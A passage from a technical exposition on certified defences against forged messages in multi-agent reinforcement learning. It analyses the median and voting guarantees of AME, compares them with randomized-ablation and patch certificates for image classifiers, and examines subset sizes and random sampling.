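These limits form a rectangle when there are two coordinates and a box when there are more. Sun and colleagues call this region the range of the benign action set.

As with discrete actions, the agent must not draw its proposals at random. In FoodCollector the network's output distribution covers every permitted acceleration, so if the agent sampled from it, the box would contain every action available to the agent. The agent avoids this by taking the mean of each distribution.

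With k = 1 there are n subsets, of which n − C are clean, so the condition becomes n − C > n/2, or C < n/2. The threat model already assumes this, so a subset size of 1 always works. Larger sizes work only if a smaller share of the messages is forged.

### A guarantee settled before deployment

The clean-majority condition depends only on n, C and k, so a designer can check it once, before training any agent. The vote check for discrete actions depends on the votes at each step, so an attacker can sometimes block it. But no attacker within the limit can block the median's certificate, so the agent needs no fallback.

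The same 15 clean pairs give a certificate in one case and not in the other because numbers have an order. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) makes the link between medians and majority votes precise for models that predict numbers and whose training data an attacker has altered. It sorts the proposed values into two classes, those at or below a chosen threshold and those above it. The median is at most the threshold when the lower class has the majority, so proving a limit on the median amounts to proving the result of a two-way vote.

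For AME, if the threshold is the highest clean value, all 15 clean pairs fall into the lower class, and the 13 contaminated pairs cannot outvote them. The clean pairs may give different accelerations, but they always vote the same way on this threshold, whereas in a vote over nine compass moves, disagreement splits the clean votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that their method also suits voting defences against attacks on a model's inputs. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) includes randomized ablation, the image-classification method that AME resembles, among the defences that turn votes into guarantees in this way.

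The attacker can still move the action within the box. If all 13 contaminated pairs propose the highest possible value, the 14th and 15th values in ascending order are the two highest clean ones, and the agent takes their midpoint. For example, if 13 clean pairs propose an eastward acceleration of 0.002 and the other two propose 0.01, the attacker can make the agent accelerate at 0.01. Similarly, when actions are discrete, an attacker can steer the vote towards an unpopular benign action.

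Smaller subsets reduce the attacker's freedom, as they do for votes. With k = 1 there are six clean proposals and two forged ones, so the attacker can push the action no higher than the midpoint of the fourth and fifth clean values. A single outlying honest message has no effect on this upper limit or on the matching lower one.

The agent cannot compute the box during an attack, but it can work out how far the attack may have moved its action. By counting replaced values as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, an agent with k = 1 knows that its action without the attack would have been between the midpoint of the second and third lowest of the eight values it sees and the midpoint of the sixth and seventh lowest. With pairs, the limits are the midpoint of the two lowest and the midpoint of the two highest of all 28 values, a range usually too wide to be useful.

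### What the box is worth

Sun and colleagues argue that actions inside the box are reasonably safe in many practical problems, especially if the benign actions are close together. If some honest messages suggest driving at 40 mph and others suggest 50 mph, 45 mph is safe too. Their other examples are a seller that keeps its price within the range supported by honest market signals, and a robot that keeps each joint between two slightly different honest movements.

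InventoryManager is another favourable case, because a distributor's loss is the distance between its stock and the demand it faces. For any one product, an order between two clean proposals misses demand by no more than the worse of the two. The guarantee is slightly weaker for the three products together. Three clean proposals may each be badly wrong about a different product, and an attacker may be able to push the median towards all three errors together. If the errors are of equal size, the total distance is √3, or about 1.7, times what any one of those proposals would have caused.

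The guarantee is useless if the box is as large as the set of permitted actions. This can happen in FoodCollector when clean pairs with information about the food lead to hard acceleration in one direction and clean pairs without it lead to exploration in the opposite direction. A designer can measure the box's width in the simulator, as with the benign action set in the discrete case. Sun and colleagues' bound on the lost reward also depends on how much the consequences of actions vary inside the box.

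The median can also be a bad action when every clean pair proposes a good one. Suppose an agent is heading north towards the round obstacle in the middle of FoodCollector. Eight clean pairs propose passing it on the left, with a sideways acceleration of −0.01, and seven propose passing on the right, with +0.01. If the attacker makes the 13 contaminated pairs propose 0, the two middle values are both 0 and the agent goes straight into the obstacle, which all 15 clean pairs would have avoided. In FoodCollector this wastes time, but a real drone would crash.

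Even without an attacker, the median can be an action that no pair proposed. If 14 honest pairs propose left and 14 propose right, the median of the 28 values is their midpoint, straight ahead. The agent can prevent this by taking the 14th value instead of averaging it with the 15th. The proof covers both values, so the certificate still holds. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe an earlier defence with this property. It protects programs that draw boxes around objects in images by running them on many noisy copies of an image and taking the median of each corner coordinate. They point out that when the program predicts two distinct boxes, a median selects one of them, whereas a mean would blend them. That holds for a single number, but taking the median of each coordinate separately can still combine numbers from different predictions.

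Chiang and colleagues also had to decide whether a certified range was good enough, so they tried all 16 combinations of the highest and lowest corner coordinates and took the one that overlapped least with the true box. The overlap is always smallest at one of these combinations. In the obstacle example, however, both extremes are safe and the collision is in the middle, so a designer who tested only the extreme actions would miss it.

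Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the box may contain unsafe actions in extreme cases, but the obstacle case doesn't seem extreme. The same problem arises in any task with two good ways around something, and honest teammates in different places have good reason to suggest different ways.

### An action that no subset proposed

When actions have two or more coordinates, the median can also be an action that no subset, clean or contaminated, proposed. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the experiments. M is any number greater than 1.

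| Proposals | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 clean pairs | 0 | 0 |
| 7 clean pairs | 1 | 1 |
| 13 contaminated pairs | −M | +M |
| Median of all 28 | 0 | 1 |

In the first coordinate, the 13 forged values come first in sorted order, followed by the eight clean zeros, so the 14th and 15th values are 0. In the second, the eight zeros come first, followed by the seven ones, so the 14th and 15th values are 1. The agent therefore takes (0, 1).

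If the first coordinate is east and the second is north, eight clean pairs propose no acceleration, seven propose accelerating north-east, and the agent accelerates due north. The certificate still holds because each coordinate lies between 0 and 1. But every clean pair proposed equal amounts of east and north, and the median doesn't preserve that relationship. If there is poison due north, the agent accelerates towards it even though all 15 clean pairs avoided it. Capping the actions doesn't prevent this, because the forged values need only lie slightly outside the clean range.

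The result depends on the choice of axes. If the designer had split the same accelerations into north-east and north-west components, all 15 clean pairs would have a north-west component of zero, and the median would be (0, 0), the action that eight of them gave. No fixed set of axes works for every situation, though a designer may know which quantities have to change together.

### Possible repairs

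When all the proposals differ, no rule can guarantee an action that some clean subset proposed, because any one of them might come from a subset with a forged message. The options are to settle for an action close to a clean proposal or to rely on the clean subsets agreeing.

An agent could compute the median and then take the actual proposal nearest to it. In the table above, with a large M, this selects a clean proposal, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) are each at distance 1 from the median. But the attacker can instead forge (−0.7, 1.7). The median is still (0, 1), and the forged proposal is now the nearest, at a distance of 0.99. The agent then takes an action outside the box, so this method loses the median's guarantee.

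Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, analyse two related rules. Their setting is a server that combines long lists of numbers from many computers, some of them hostile. The medoid is the proposal with the smallest total distance to all the others. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals, and need not be one of them. Cambus and colleagues limit how far each can be from the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the honest proposals. Putting FoodCollector's numbers into their formulas, with two forged messages, gives these worst-case limits in multiples of the ball's radius:

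| Rule | k = 1 (2 of 8 proposals contaminated) | k = 2 (13 of 28 contaminated) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each coordinate | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Geometric median | 3 | 15 |
| Medoid | 5 | 29 |

The bounds for the geometric median and the medoid become very loose when almost half the proposals are contaminated, as is the case when AME uses pairs. Neither rule guarantees an action inside the box. With M = 2 in the example, the medoid is the forged proposal (−2, 2). Cambus and colleagues also show that the geometric median can leave the honest region. If a third of the proposals are at each of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the honest ones are all at (0, 0) and (1, 0), the geometric median falls inside the triangle, off the line between the honest points.

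A stronger guarantee would keep the action inside the convex hull of the clean proposals, the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. In the example, the hull is the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which excludes (0, 1). With d coordinates and f faulty processes, a group needs at least (d+1)f + 1 processes to agree on a point in the hull. Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, tried to lower this number by relaxing the requirement, but found that it stayed the same even when the output had to stay within the hull in only two coordinates at a time. Requiring this for only one coordinate at a time, which gives the box, removes the dependence on d.

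FoodCollector is small enough that a single action lies in the hull of the clean proposals whichever two messages are forged. There are 28 possible choices of two forged messages, and each leaves a different set of 15 clean pairs. Any three of these choices involve at most six messages, so at least two messages lie outside all three. The pair they form is clean in every case, so its proposal lies in all three hulls. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite collection of convex regions in the plane share a point, then all of them do, so all 28 hulls share a point. The agent could find such an action by solving a small optimization problem at each step.

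With n messages, d coordinates and C forgeries, the same argument works for subsets of k messages only if n − (d+1)C ≥ k. InventoryManager has nine messages and three coordinates, so with two forgeries the argument works for single messages but not for pairs. For a robot arm with seven joints and two forgeries, the argument would need 17 messages even for single-message subsets, while the median needs five.

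The hull doesn't solve the obstacle problem, because with one coordinate it is the same as the range, and straight ahead still lies between left and right. Voting over discretised actions can solve it. The designer divides the accelerations into cells, and each pair votes for the cell that contains its proposal. If a cell passes the vote check, some clean pair proposed an action in it. But the attacker can block the check again. In the obstacle example, "straight ahead" wins with 13 votes, one short of passing, so the agent learns only that it has no certificate. Making the cells smaller spreads the clean votes over more of them, but larger cells may group a safe action with a dangerous one.

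A designer who knows which discrete choice the agent faces, such as passing left or right, can combine the two methods by voting on that choice and then taking the median of the proposals on the winning side. The median step requires the clean proposals on that side to outnumber the contaminated ones. With k = 1 and two forgeries, five of the eight votes are enough, since at least three of them are clean. With pairs, up to 13 of the 28 votes may be contaminated, so the winning side needs 27.

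## Ablation certificates in image classification

AME's counting argument has a close predecessor in image classification, where an attacker changes a few pixels of a picture to any colours it likes so that a neural network mislabels the picture. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, defended a classifier by having it vote over random selections of pixels. Soheil Feizi later co-wrote the AME paper, and the two methods share most of their arithmetic. However, an image certificate rules out any change of label, whereas AME's certificate only keeps the agent's action within the benign action set.

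### Voting over random pixels

An image has d pixels, and the attacker may alter up to ρ of them. To classify the image, the defence makes many copies. In each copy it keeps k randomly chosen pixels and marks the rest as missing. A network trained on such copies labels each one, and the defence outputs the most common label. The number k corresponds to AME's ablation size, with pixels in place of messages.

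The network has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore replaced each grey value s, between 0 and 1, with the two numbers s and 1 − s, and encoded each missing pixel as two zeros. A real pixel's two numbers add up to 1, so no real pixel has the same encoding as a missing one. AME needs no such marker because its base policy takes only k messages as input. An image classifier can't leave out missing pixels as easily, since a pixel means little without its position.

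A copy avoids the attack if all k of its pixels come from the d − ρ that the attacker left alone. The chance that it contains at least one altered pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − binom(d−ρ,k) / binom(d,k).

The same formula gives AME's share of contaminated subsets, with n messages in place of d pixels and C forgeries in place of ρ altered pixels.

A copy without altered pixels is identical before and after the attack, so it gets the same label. The attack can therefore raise or lower the share of copies that get any particular label by at most Δ. Let p_A be the share that get the winning label A, out of all possible copies of the unaltered image. Levine and Feizi give two conditions, and the label cannot change if either holds:

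- **Majority condition:** p_A > ½ + Δ. Label A keeps more than half of the copies whatever the attacker does.
- **Lead condition:** p_A − p_B > 2Δ for every other label B. Label A stays ahead even if the attacker takes a share Δ away from A and gives all of it to B.

A label that meets the majority condition always meets the lead condition too.

Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With k = 45 and eight altered pixels, about 38% of copies contain at least one of them, so label A needs more than 88% of the copies. With 12 altered pixels, more than half of the copies contain at least one, so this setting can certify at most 11 altered pixels, even if every copy gets the same label.

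### Why thousands of copies are necessary

An agent in FoodCollector can run its network on all 28 pairs of messages, but an image classifier cannot be run on every choice of 45 pixels out of 784, because there are about 4 × 10^73 of them. The defence therefore estimates p_A from a random sample, which may by chance contain too large a share of votes for the winning label. To allow for this, Levine and Feizi replace the observed share with a lower confidence bound, a slightly smaller figure that the true share exceeds with 95% confidence.

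A small sample makes this bound too low to be useful. If 90 of 100 copies get label A, the bound is about 84%, below the 88% needed for the eight-pixel certificate. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get label A, the bound is about 89.5%, which is enough. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to identify the likely winner and 10,000 to bound its share.

The ablation certificates relied on the majority condition, which needs a bound for only one label. The lead condition needs bounds that hold simultaneously for all the labels, and these bounds get looser as the number of labels grows. Each certificate may still be wrong with a probability of up to 5%. The classifier's answer also comes from a sample, so the classifier abstains when the leading labels are too close to separate.

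### What the pixel certificates achieved

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST and on two sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. The median certificate in the table is the largest number of altered pixels that the classifier provably withstands on at least half of the test images, with misclassified images counting as failures.

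| Images | Pixels (d) | Pixels kept (k) | Accuracy of an undefended network | Accuracy with voting | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The defence reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST but by about 15 percentage points on each set of photographs. The choice of k involves the same compromise as in AME. On MNIST, accuracy was only 32% with five pixels in each copy. It rose steadily with k and reached 98.8% at k = 100, but by then the median certificate had fallen from eight pixels to four, because each altered pixel appeared in more of the copies.

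The ImageNet median is low partly because the classifier mislabelled many images. Among the images it labelled correctly, the median certificate was 33 pixels. By the formula for Δ, even a unanimous vote could certify at most 34 pixels, so nearly all the copies must have agreed on at least half of these images.

A method that Lee and colleagues published the same year had median certificates of four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison understates the difference from Levine and Feizi's method, because Lee and colleagues counted each of a pixel's three colour values separately. Their method replaced the dropped pixels with random colours instead of marking them as missing, so the network could not tell which pixels were real. Using simplified assumptions, Levine and Feizi estimated that one of their own copies of an ImageNet-sized image carries about 116,000 bits of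 information about the original, against about 51,000 for one of Lee and colleagues'.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their own classifier on 275 MNIST images. The attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with 22 for the best earlier defence and nine for an undefended network. A stronger attack might need fewer than 31, but the certificate guarantees that no attack altering eight or fewer can succeed on the median image.

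Later work tried to narrow the gap or reduce the computation. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derived a tighter guarantee for the same voting scheme. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, still call the approach computationally demanding because the number of subsets grows quickly. Their alternative assigns labels according to rectangular boxes in the space of possible images, without voting. They report better certificates than earlier methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

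### Patches and exact certificates

Someone attacking a road-sign classifier is more likely to put a sticker on the sign than to alter scattered pixels. The sticker can have any pattern, but the pixels it alters are all in one patch. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used this by keeping neighbouring pixels instead of scattered ones.

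They illustrate the gain with an image of 8 by 8 pixels and a patch of 3 by 3. Four pixels kept at random include part of the patch in about 46% of copies. A block of 2 by 2 overlaps the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions, or 25%. Both methods keep four pixels, but those in a block usually fall inside or outside the patch together.

Keeping a vertical column of pixels worked best in their experiments. In an image w pixels wide, a column s pixels wide has w possible positions, because a column that runs past one edge wraps around to the other. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of these columns. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so if the columns are four pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch touches eight of the 32. The classifier can run its network on all 32 columns, so it needs no sampling and the certificate holds with certainty. By the lead condition, the patch cannot change the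 label if that label is more than 16 votes ahead of every other. A lead of exactly 16 is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours that label.

Because there was no estimation error, the network could also abstain on a column with no useful information or vote for several labels at once. This raised the certificates substantially on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10. AME's base policy can do neither.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose labels provably stay the same under any attack within the limit. Against 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, column voting reached 57.6%, up from 30.3% for the best earlier certified defence. Against 42-by-42 patches on ImageNet, it reached only 13.9%, and its accuracy on unattacked images was just 44.6%. A narrow column of a photograph often doesn't show enough of the object.

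PatchCleanser, published in 2022, hides a small part of the image with a mask, using a fixed set of positions chosen so that at least one mask covers the patch wherever it is. If the network gives every masked copy the same label, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every mask to it in turn. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, the defence outputs that label.

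This defence works when the network labels the original image correctly under every pair of masks. The copy that hides the patch then keeps the correct label through the second round. A copy with a wrong label fails that round because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image. Its own method masks images in a single round, covering every possible patch position six times.

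| Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Column voting | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Both masking methods used a newer type of network than column voting, but this explains only part of the difference. With an older type of network, PatchCleanser still certified 53.0%. PatchCleanser's 62.1% figure also appears in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

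The CertMask figure deserves more caution. When the copies disagree, the method outputs a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The six copies that hide the patch should give the correct label. But an attacker who lets a seventh copy keep the correct label seems able to avoid the exact count. The method would then follow the majority, which consists of copies the attacker can influence.

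All these certificates assume a limit on the size of the patch, much as AME assumes a limit C on forged messages. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises column and block voting for this assumption, because flaws in medical images may be irregular or spread over several regions.

### Pixels compared with messages

A message is more like a patch than a pixel, because an attacker who forges it controls all its numbers at once. Sun and colleagues describe the attack on messages as a special case of altering a limited number of inputs. In FoodCollector, two forged messages change up to 16 of the 64 message numbers. If AME kept 16 random numbers regardless of message boundaries, fewer than one in 200 possible selections would avoid the attack. If it keeps two whole messages, which also contain 16 numbers, 15 of the 28 possible pairs avoid it.

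The attacker alters a much smaller share of the input in image classification than in communication between agents. Sixteen altered pixels are about 0.03% of an ImageNet image, while two forged messages are a quarter of those an agent in FoodCollector receives from its teammates. The image classifier can discard 98% of the pixels and still have about 1,000 left, whereas an agent with eight messages must keep at least one, which is an eighth of its input.

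An agent with a short list of messages can try every subset, so its certificate holds with certainty. Sun and colleagues argue that the probabilistic image certificate does not suit an agent that makes many decisions in a row, because the chance of at least one error grows with every step. At 95% confidence per step, an average of up to ten of the 200 certificates in a FoodCollector episode could be wrong.

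The objection is less serious than it appears. If each step's certificate fails with probability at most 0.025%, the chance of any failure over 200 steps is at most 5%. In the earlier example, where 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree, this stricter standard lowers the bound only from about 89.5% to 89%, which is still enough to certify eight pixels. Levine and Feizi also repeated their MNIST and ImageNet tests at 99.9% confidence, using ten times as many copies to compute the bound, and the median certificates did not change. The main drawback is that the network must run thousands of times per decision, which small teams of agents can avoid.

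Sun and colleagues also point out that the image method works only for discrete outputs. AME takes the median for accelerations and stock orders, and the image method has no equivalent step.

### When the vote guarantees an unchanged action

The lead condition carries over directly to messages. If B is the number of contaminated subsets, the proof takes four steps:

1. The clean subsets cast the same votes with or without the attack.
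2. The attacker can take at most B votes away from the leading action, a.
3. It can give at most B votes to any rival action, b.
4. The lead of a over b therefore shrinks by at most 2B.

The unchanged-output certificate guarantees that the agent takes action a, whatever the forged messages contain, if votes(a) − votes(b) > 2B for every rival action b. The table compares the lead this certificate requires with the number of votes the vote check requires to certify a benign action. The figures come from the formulas, not experiments.

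| Messages (n) | Forged (C) | Messages per subset (k) | All subsets | Contaminated (B) | Votes for a benign action | Lead for an unchanged action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | more than 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 28 | 7 | 8 | more than 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | more than 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 13 | 14 | more than 26 |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 435 | 57 | 58 | more than 114 |

In the main FoodCollector setting, with N = 9, C = 2 and k = 2, the lead must be greater than 26. A vote of 27 to 1 gives a lead of exactly 26, so the vote must be unanimous.

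With k = 1, the winning action must lead by more than four of the eight votes. A vote of seven to one qualifies, and so does a split of six, one and one. A vote of six to two does not, because the attacker can forge two of the six messages and force a four-to-four tie.

The condition is easier to meet in larger teams. With 30 messages and two forgeries, the winner needs to lead by just over a quarter of the votes.

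These counts describe the votes before the attack, which is how image researchers usually measure certified accuracy on a test set. A deployed agent has only the votes after the attack. The lead condition applies to those votes too, because the attack can change the count for any action by at most B. If the lead after the attack is greater than 2B, the forgeries have not changed the agent's action.

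But the attacker may already have reduced the lead by 2B when the agent counts the votes. To guarantee that the check passes during an attack, the honest votes need a lead of more than 4B. For k = 1 and two forgeries, the lead would have to exceed eight, which is impossible with eight votes. Even if all eight honest messages favour north-east, two forgeries can change the vote to six against two, and a lead of four is too small to certify. With pairs, the attacker can prevent certification by changing the vote of one contaminated pair.

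Image classifiers have the same difficulty. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2026) shows that the usual masking defences can recover the correct label of an attacked image but cannot certify it. They issue a certificate only if every masked copy agrees with the network's label for the whole image, and a successful patch has changed that label. Voting over small parts can certify an attacked image, but with lower accuracy.

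MRCert tests how many patches an image seems to contain and uses more masks where necessary. On ImageNet, with 16-pixel patches, it certified 35.1% of images after an attack, whereas PatchCURE, which Zhou and colleagues treat as the state of the art, failed completely.

### Why AME accepts a weaker guarantee

In the main FoodCollector setting, AME's vote check is guaranteed to pass during an attack if 14 clean pairs agree. The attacker can always block the unchanged-output check, however many clean pairs agree, so that check would be of little use to an agent that has to act at every step.

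The weaker guarantee is also less of a drawback for an agent than for a classifier. An image usually has one correct label, so a different label is a mistake. An agent looking for food can often go north or north-east and arrive at nearly the same time, and its teammates may recommend different routes because they have seen different parts of the world. Requiring one fixed action would treat this disagreement as a failure. The argument is weaker when the benign action set includes bad moves.

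Image researchers sometimes relax the guarantee too. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) examines certificates guaranteeing that the correct label stays among a classifier's highest-ranked labels, but not necessarily first. The experiments measured how many top labels the certificate had to include for each ImageNet image. A shorter list is more informative, as is a smaller benign action set.

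Agents might obtain the stronger guarantee with larger subsets by adapting PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking. An agent with eight messages could hide every possible pair in turn, leaving six messages, and then hide a second pair wherever the resulting action differs from the majority's. By the same argument as for images, if the honest messages lead to the same action whichever two pairs the agent hides, two forgeries cannot alter that action.

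This still requires unanimity, but the subsets that must agree contain four to six messages, so they hold more shared information than pairs and are more likely to agree. In FoodCollector, at least five teammates would need to have reported the blue food, because otherwise hiding four messages could remove every report of it. The base policy would also need training on subsets of different sizes, and the agent might have to run it several hundred times per decision instead of 28.

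## How large the subsets can be and how many there are

A larger k gives each decision more information, but it leaves a smaller share of the subsets clean and greatly increases their number. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that meets the clean-majority condition, and they used it in their main experiments.

### The largest subset with a clean majority

A subset of k messages leaves n − k messages outside it, and it is clean if all C forged messages are among those. The chance that one forged message falls outside a random subset is (n−k)/n. Given that, the chance for another is (n−k−1)/(n−1), and so on for all C of them. The clean share of the subsets is therefore a product of C fractions:

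clean share = (n−k)/n × (n−k−1)/(n−1) × … × (n−k−C+1)/(n−C+1).

Every numerator shrinks as k grows, so the clean share falls and exceeds one half only up to some largest k. For a team of ten facing two forged messages, n is 9. With k = 2 the clean share is 7/9 × 6/8, or 58%. With k = 3 it is 6/9 × 5/8, or 42%. The largest k is therefore 2, which gives 36 subsets. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

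| Team size (N) | Messages (n) | Forged (C) | Largest k | Clean share | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 63% | 56 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 54% | 28 |
| 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 63% | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 56% | 126 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 58% | 36 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 9 |
| 30 | 29 | 1 | 14 | 52% | 77,558,760 |
| 30 | 29 | 2 | 8 | 52% | 4,292,145 |
| 30 | 29 | 3 | 5 | 55% | 118,755 |
| 100 | 99 | 3 | 20 | 50.4% | about 4 × 10^20 |

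Sun and colleagues expect the number of subsets to stay small because practical teams are small, and give the team of ten as their example. This holds for about ten agents, but with 30 the number depends heavily on C. It is largest for the weakest attacker, who can forge only one message, because k can then be almost half of n.

### Two kinds of growth

How fast the number of subsets grows depends on how C changes as the team grows. Suppose the attacker can always forge a fixed share c of the messages, as it might if every sender were equally easy to hack. Each message in a subset is honest with probability about 1 − c, so about (1−c)^k of the subsets are clean. The exact share is slightly lower because each honest message drawn leaves fewer honest ones to draw. A clean majority requires (1−c)^k > ½, which limits k to 6 if the attacker forges 10% of the messages, 3 at 20% and 1 at 30%, however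 large the team is.

| Messages (n) | 10% forged | 20% forged | 30% forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | k = 5: 15,504 subsets | k = 2: 190 | k = 1: 20 |
| 50 | k = 6: 15,890,700 | k = 3: 19,600 | k = 1: 50 |
| 100 | k = 6: 1,192,052,400 | k = 3: 161,700 | k = 1: 100 |
| 200 | k = 6: 82,408,626,300 | k = 3: 1,313,400 | k = 1: 200 |

If k stays fixed, the number of subsets grows only as a power of n. With k = 3, doubling the number of messages multiplies the number of subsets by about eight. With k = 6 the factor is closer to 70, so even polynomial growth soon requires a lot of computation.

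Now suppose C stays fixed while the team grows, as it might if hacking each channel costs the attacker money and effort. The clean share is then about (1−k/n)^C, and a clean majority requires

k/n < 1 − 2^(−1/C).

The subset size k is limited to 50% of the n messages for one forgery, 29% for two and 21% for three. At these limits k grows in proportion to n, so the number of subsets grows exponentially. With three forgeries and large n, each additional message multiplies the number of subsets by about 1.66, and ten more multiply it by about 160.

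Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran into the same growth with *FLCert*, a defence for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. FLCert trains one model on each group of devices and takes a majority vote among the models. One hundred devices can form 1.73 × 10^13 groups of ten, so FLCert can train models for only a small sample of the groups.

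The designer can avoid the exponential growth by choosing a smaller k. With 99 messages and three forgeries, the condition allows subsets of up to 20, including pairs, of which there are only 4,851. The drawback is that the base policy then chooses each action from two reports instead of 20.

### Running many subsets at once

The agent can run the network on all the subsets in less time than it would take to run them one after another, because no run depends on another. All the runs use the same history, so the agent can combine the subsets into one batch of inputs and evaluate them together on a graphics processor.

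If the FoodCollector network, which has two hidden layers of 64 units, were scaled to a team of 30, the agent's own observation would contain 240 numbers and five messages would add 40. One run would then need about 23,000 multiplications. Running the network on all 118,755 subsets of five messages would take about 2.7 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in milliseconds. The 77,558,760 subsets of 14 would take about 2.1 trillion, or around a second. Evaluating the 4 × 10^20 subsets in the last row of the first table would be impractical on any computer.

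The agent can also reuse computation across subsets. The network's first layer multiplies each input by fixed weights and adds up the results, so the agent needs to compute each message's contribution in each input slot only once. For each subset of five messages, it then adds the relevant contributions to that of its own observation. This reduces the multiplications to about a fifth.

These estimates assume a very small network. If each run takes a thousand times as many multiplications, 118,755 runs become a burden. Parallel hardware saves time but doesn't reduce the energy a drone draws from its battery, so larger networks need fewer subsets.

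### Voting on a random sample

Sun and colleagues' answer is to draw D different subsets at random and vote on those. For continuous actions, the certificate now holds only if more than half of the drawn subsets are clean. Let T be the number of all subsets, G the number of clean ones and B = T − G the number of contaminated ones. The number of clean subsets in the draw follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without putting anything back. The probability of a clean majority is

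p = [ Σ binom(G,j) · binom(B,D−j) ] / binom(T,D), summed over every whole number j from more than D/2 up to D.

Each term counts the draws that contain exactly j clean subsets. With N = 9, C = 2 and k = 2, the values are T = 28, G = 15 and B = 13. For D = 5, the agent needs at least three clean pairs. Of the 98,280 possible draws, 35,490 contain three clean pairs, 17,745 contain four and 3,003 contain five, so the probability of drawing at least three is 0.57.

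| Pairs drawn (D) | Probability of a clean majority | Expected steps without one, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 93 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 86 |
| 15 | 0.66 | 69 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 96 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 28 |
| 26 | 0.72 | 56 |
| 27 | 1 | 0 |
| 28 | 1 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues write that a larger D makes the guarantee more likely, but the table shows that this fails when D goes from an odd number to the next even one. An even draw can split equally, and half is not a majority, so the agent should draw an odd number of pairs. If it draws 27, the guarantee is certain, because leaving out one pair still leaves at least 14 clean pairs against at most 13 others.

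A sample of 15 pairs gives a weak guarantee over a whole episode. The chance of a clean majority at every one of the 200 steps is about 10^−36, and on average 69 steps lack one. At those steps, an attacker who controls every contaminated pair can push the median outside the range of the benign actions. A weaker attacker may not be able to. Sun and colleagues found AME more robust than undefended agents even with D = 1, but no proof covers that result.

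The sample does so badly because k = 2 is the limit for FoodCollector, where only 54% of the pairs are clean. A larger team can choose k below its limit, and then a small sample is enough. The next table is for 29 messages and three forgeries. Its last column gives roughly how many subsets the agent must draw at each step to have a 95% chance of a clean majority throughout a 200-step episode.

| k | All subsets | Clean share | Subsets to draw |
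|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 406 | 80% | 25 |
| 3 | 3,654 | 71% | 60 |
| 4 | 23,751 | 63% | 175 |
| 5 | 118,755 | 55% | 1,000 |

At k = 5, the agent can sample about 1,000 subsets instead of running on all 118,755, and at k = 4 it needs fewer than 200. The number of samples needed depends mostly on how far the clean share exceeds one half, and hardly at all on the total number of subsets. Reducing k from 5 to 4 therefore cuts the number of runs by more than 80%, but each decision uses one fewer message.

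### Why the draw must be secret

These probabilities describe the agent's random draw after the forged messages are fixed. An attacker that can predict the draw can forge the messages that appear most often in it.

In FoodCollector this lowers the probability that a 15-pair sample has a clean majority from 0.66 to zero. Whichever 15 pairs the agent draws, the attacker can contaminate at least eight by forging two messages. If no message appears in more than four of the pairs, at least six messages appear in exactly four. Two of those six are never paired with each other, so forging both contaminates eight pairs. If some message appears in five or more pairs, the attacker forges it and the message that appears most often in the remaining pairs, which also contaminates at least eight.

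The agent therefore has to draw again at every step, after the messages arrive, using random numbers the attacker cannot reproduce. An ordinary random-number generator with a fixed seed would not work, because an attacker with a copy of the agent's software could run the same generator.

### What the sampled vote proves for discrete actions

For discrete actions, Sun and colleagues use the number of votes the winner actually received, v. If v is greater than B, the action is certainly benign, as in the full vote. Otherwise they state that it is benign with probability at least

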